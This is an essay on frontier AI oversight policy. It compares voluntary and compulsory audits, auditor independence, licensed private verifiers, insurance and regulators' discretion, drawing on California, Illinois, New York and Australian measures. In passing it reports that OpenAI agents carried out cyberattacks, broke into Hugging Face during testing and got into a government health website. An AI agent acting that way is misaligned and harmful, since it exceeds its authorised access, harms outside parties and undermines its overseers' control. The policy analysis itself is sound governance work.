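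The law did not require anyone outside the company to audit the framework. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 created a system of auditors but left audits voluntary. AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit compliance with California's AI laws. SB 813 adds a higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which a state agency has recognised for their expertise in assessing AI risks.

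Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued over harm from its AI can point to an audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered a larger reward: courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing harm that leads to a $500 million lawsuit, and a 50 percent chance of losing that lawsuit. Its expected cost is roughly $2.5 million a year.

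| | Chance of losing the lawsuit | Expected cost a year | Saving from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50% | $2.5 million | – |
| Audit is relevant evidence | 40% | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Court presumes reasonable care | 20% | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more. On these invented figures, the savings from the presumption would have covered that cost, but the savings from the weaker rule do not. The presumption would also have made it harder for victims to win when an auditor had missed the problem.

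The statute refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", so having had an audit is relevant whatever the auditor found. But a person suing the developer might use the findings to show that the company knew about a danger. An auditor's report must list deficiencies and how to remedy them, according to Mondaq's account of the California laws, and the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. A developer that expects bad findings therefore has a reason to avoid an audit or look for a lenient auditor.

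Help in court also benefits a firm only after someone has been harmed and sues, whereas inspection relief saves it something every year. That help is worth more when lawsuits are likely, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, the size of the court award hardly matters to it.

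### From voluntary to compulsory audits

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry them out faster and to consult experts on going further. The ideas under study included placing verifiers inside frontier companies to conduct regular audits, and having verifiers check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

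In recommendations published on 18 November, the experts proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of 15 days, and that the state would license auditors and could revoke their licences.

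One of the panel's smaller recommendations works against the others. It would fund a public computing project through a surcharge on what AI companies pay their auditors. Even when audits are compulsory, a developer could reduce the surcharge by buying a less thorough audit.

None of this is law yet. California's legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. If the state adopts the panel's plan, every covered developer would face testing, so the reward for volunteering would lose most of its purpose.

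Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires every large developer to have the same annual audit from 2028. The state therefore can't encourage developers to be careful by promising them less scrutiny. But nobody has to decide which developers deserve relief, and companies with something to hide can't opt out. The total cost is modest because the industry is so small. Ten audits at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year.

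New York's RAISE Act relies on disclosure and fines. The Paypers reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them, and a research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help review the frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and triples after that. For the smallest company the law covers, which the EU could fine €15 million, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about the price of one moderately thorough audit.

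These laws overlap, as federal and state inspections did under the EPA's Performance Track, so relief from any one authority is less valuable. A developer that earned less scrutiny from the EU would still face an annual audit in Illinois and filing requirements in New York and California.

### The White House accord and Australia's plan

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. Meta signed this accord but not the EU's code. The two documents differ in many ways, but it is easier for a company to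 make a promise that no regulator will check.

Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these companies would have to maintain security controls, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly to the government. A new regulator would enforce these duties. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the rules would start. It made the announcement alongside the findings of a review into how OpenAI agents had got into a government health website.

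In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government expand its "limited use protections", which reward candour by restricting how authorities can use information about an incident against the company that volunteered it. These protections do not appear in the November announcement, but the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar.

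Such protection would leave inspections unchanged, so it would avoid the main danger of inspection relief. It would also encourage disclosure by developers that have no further relief to gain. In Stafford's model, these developers stop disclosing unless disclosure carries no fine. The protection would cover less as reporting duties grow, because a company can't volunteer what it must report. It would matter most for near misses and vulnerabilities, which may fall outside the legal definition of an incident.

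### Licensed private verifiers

California's register of auditors is a cautious version of "regulatory markets", an approach advocated by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. As AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises it, the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each developer must pay one of these regulators for oversight. Dean Ball, who also favours regulating companies rather than models, has proposed a similar scheme that he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned his version into model legislation.

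Supporters of private verification argue that agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives since July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials. Connecticut is running a pilot in which a state department can approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates help companies in court but don't fully protect them.

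The objection is that a developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. Verifiers would then compete to give developers what they want, which may be a quick and friendly audit. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says in the same article that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

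These statements come from people with a view on the matter, but they fit the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more honestly once the regulator assigned them and paid them from a central fund. California's laws do only part of this. They forbid an auditor to accept payment that depends on the result or to audit its own earlier work. According to CalMatters' summary of AB 1405, an auditor also may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An auditor that obeys all these rules can still lose next year's contract for being too strict.

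Because there are so few developers, auditors depend heavily on each contract. If five developers paid equal fees, an auditor that worked for all of them would get a fifth of its frontier-audit income from each, and an auditor that worked for two would get half from each. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The California panel also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the developers' own safety staff, and let the groups control what they publish.

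### Government examiners first

The most detailed alternative is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would have government examiners do all the checking at first. They would test models and keep a standing team at each developer, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. ARI thinks no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet, and designed its plan to work even if one never develops.

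If such a market did develop, private verifiers would join in stages. At first, the government would examine each developer, and so would a verifier that the developer chose. Later, two verifiers would assess each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between two assessments would lead to a review.

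That last rule makes a lenient verifier less useful to a developer. Suppose the verifier a developer chose would find a serious fault 20 percent of the time, and the assigned verifier 70 percent. If their chances of finding it are independent, both miss it in 24 percent of cases. In 62 percent of cases, one reports it and the other doesn't, which triggers the review. The chances won't be fully independent, because a developer that hides a system from one verifier will hide it from the other.

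ARI also distinguishes two tasks that "audit" can blur: checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and judging whether that framework is good enough. Private verifiers could help with the checking, but ARI would always leave the judgment to the government. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company writes its own framework and has a reason to promise little.

Under this plan, scrutiny of a developer can rise, for instance after an incident or a whistleblower's complaint, but good conduct does not reduce it. Passing an examination also gives a developer no protection in court. The regulator would spread good practices by regularly raising the minimum standards, and could use one developer's stronger precautions as a model for everyone. A developer that improves its precautions may therefore face a stricter rule, which discourages improvement unless the developer expects the new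 rule to burden its rivals more.

### Compulsory audits and release dates

Supporters of compulsory audits disagree about how well companies would take part. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment only serves a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both could be right, because a compulsory audit probably gets less cooperation from a careful developer than a voluntary one would, but it also reaches careless developers that would never have volunteered.

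Some proposals would also make a developer wait for the audit result before it releases a model. The threat of delay gives auditors strong leverage over developers that are racing each other, but the wait is hard to fit into the industry's schedule. Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, while an audit with moderate assurance takes at least several months. A regulator that required a full audit before each release would have to slow the industry down, settle for a shallow check or keep auditors on site permanently. This makes California's interest in placing verifiers inside the companies easier to understand.

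A check before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they broke into Hugging Face. ARI therefore applies its rules to models that developers use internally as well as those they sell, and the California panel wants independent testing to begin during training.

### Insurance

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes liability insurance for developers instead of verifiers that developers choose themselves. An insurer would assess a developer's risks before setting a price and would lose its own money if it underestimated them, whereas a verifier that overlooks a danger mainly risks its reputation.

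Insurance could also reward the verified adoption of certain practices more than lighter audits do. Suppose a developer must buy $1 billion of cover and has a 1 percent chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The premium has to be at least $10 million. If the insurer believes the practices would halve the risk, it can lower the premium by $5 million, about nine times the $550,000 in fees that a developer might save from a shallower audit.

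The insurer has to know that the practices halve the risk, though, and catastrophes are too rare to confirm this from past losses, so the first premiums would be guesses. The insurer's loss is also capped at the policy limit. With a $1 billion limit, it would pay $1 billion for a disaster that did $50 billion of damage, so it has little incentive to prevent damage beyond the limit. Insurance suits harms that are large enough to sue over and common enough to price, such as ordinary cyberattacks.

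### How much discretion officials should have

Every scheme that varies scrutiny gives someone the power to decide who gets more. Officials could use that power to punish a company that criticises the government or to spare one that employs many voters. According to ARI, the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, a developer can't know how to get its next model released, and has more reason to seek political favour than to improve its safety practices. The Commission's warning that companies outside the code "may" receive more requests is much milder, but it also lets officials choose the targets.

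Personal ties add to the worry, because the few people who understand frontier AI move between its critics, regulators and developers. Ball now works at OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since become chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, and one of his co-writers now works for the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. ARI's proposal would restrict such moves for examiners and rotate the teams that examine each developer.

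It addresses the problem of discretion mainly by writing the criteria into law and letting courts apply them. Officials could stop a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Ordinary penalties would also depend on criteria in the statute, and the scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

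Published criteria also let honest developers know what earns lighter scrutiny, but a dishonest developer can use them to find the limits. The EPA published the dates on which its monitors would sample the air, and pollution fell on those days. A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing what earns lighter scrutiny and what ends it, while keeping the timing of surprise visits and its test questions secret.

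It would still need some freedom to follow a suspicion, which served inspectors in Gujarat well. ARI lets an incident report or a whistleblower trigger an extra examination, but an inspector with only a hunch would have to wait for the next scheduled one.
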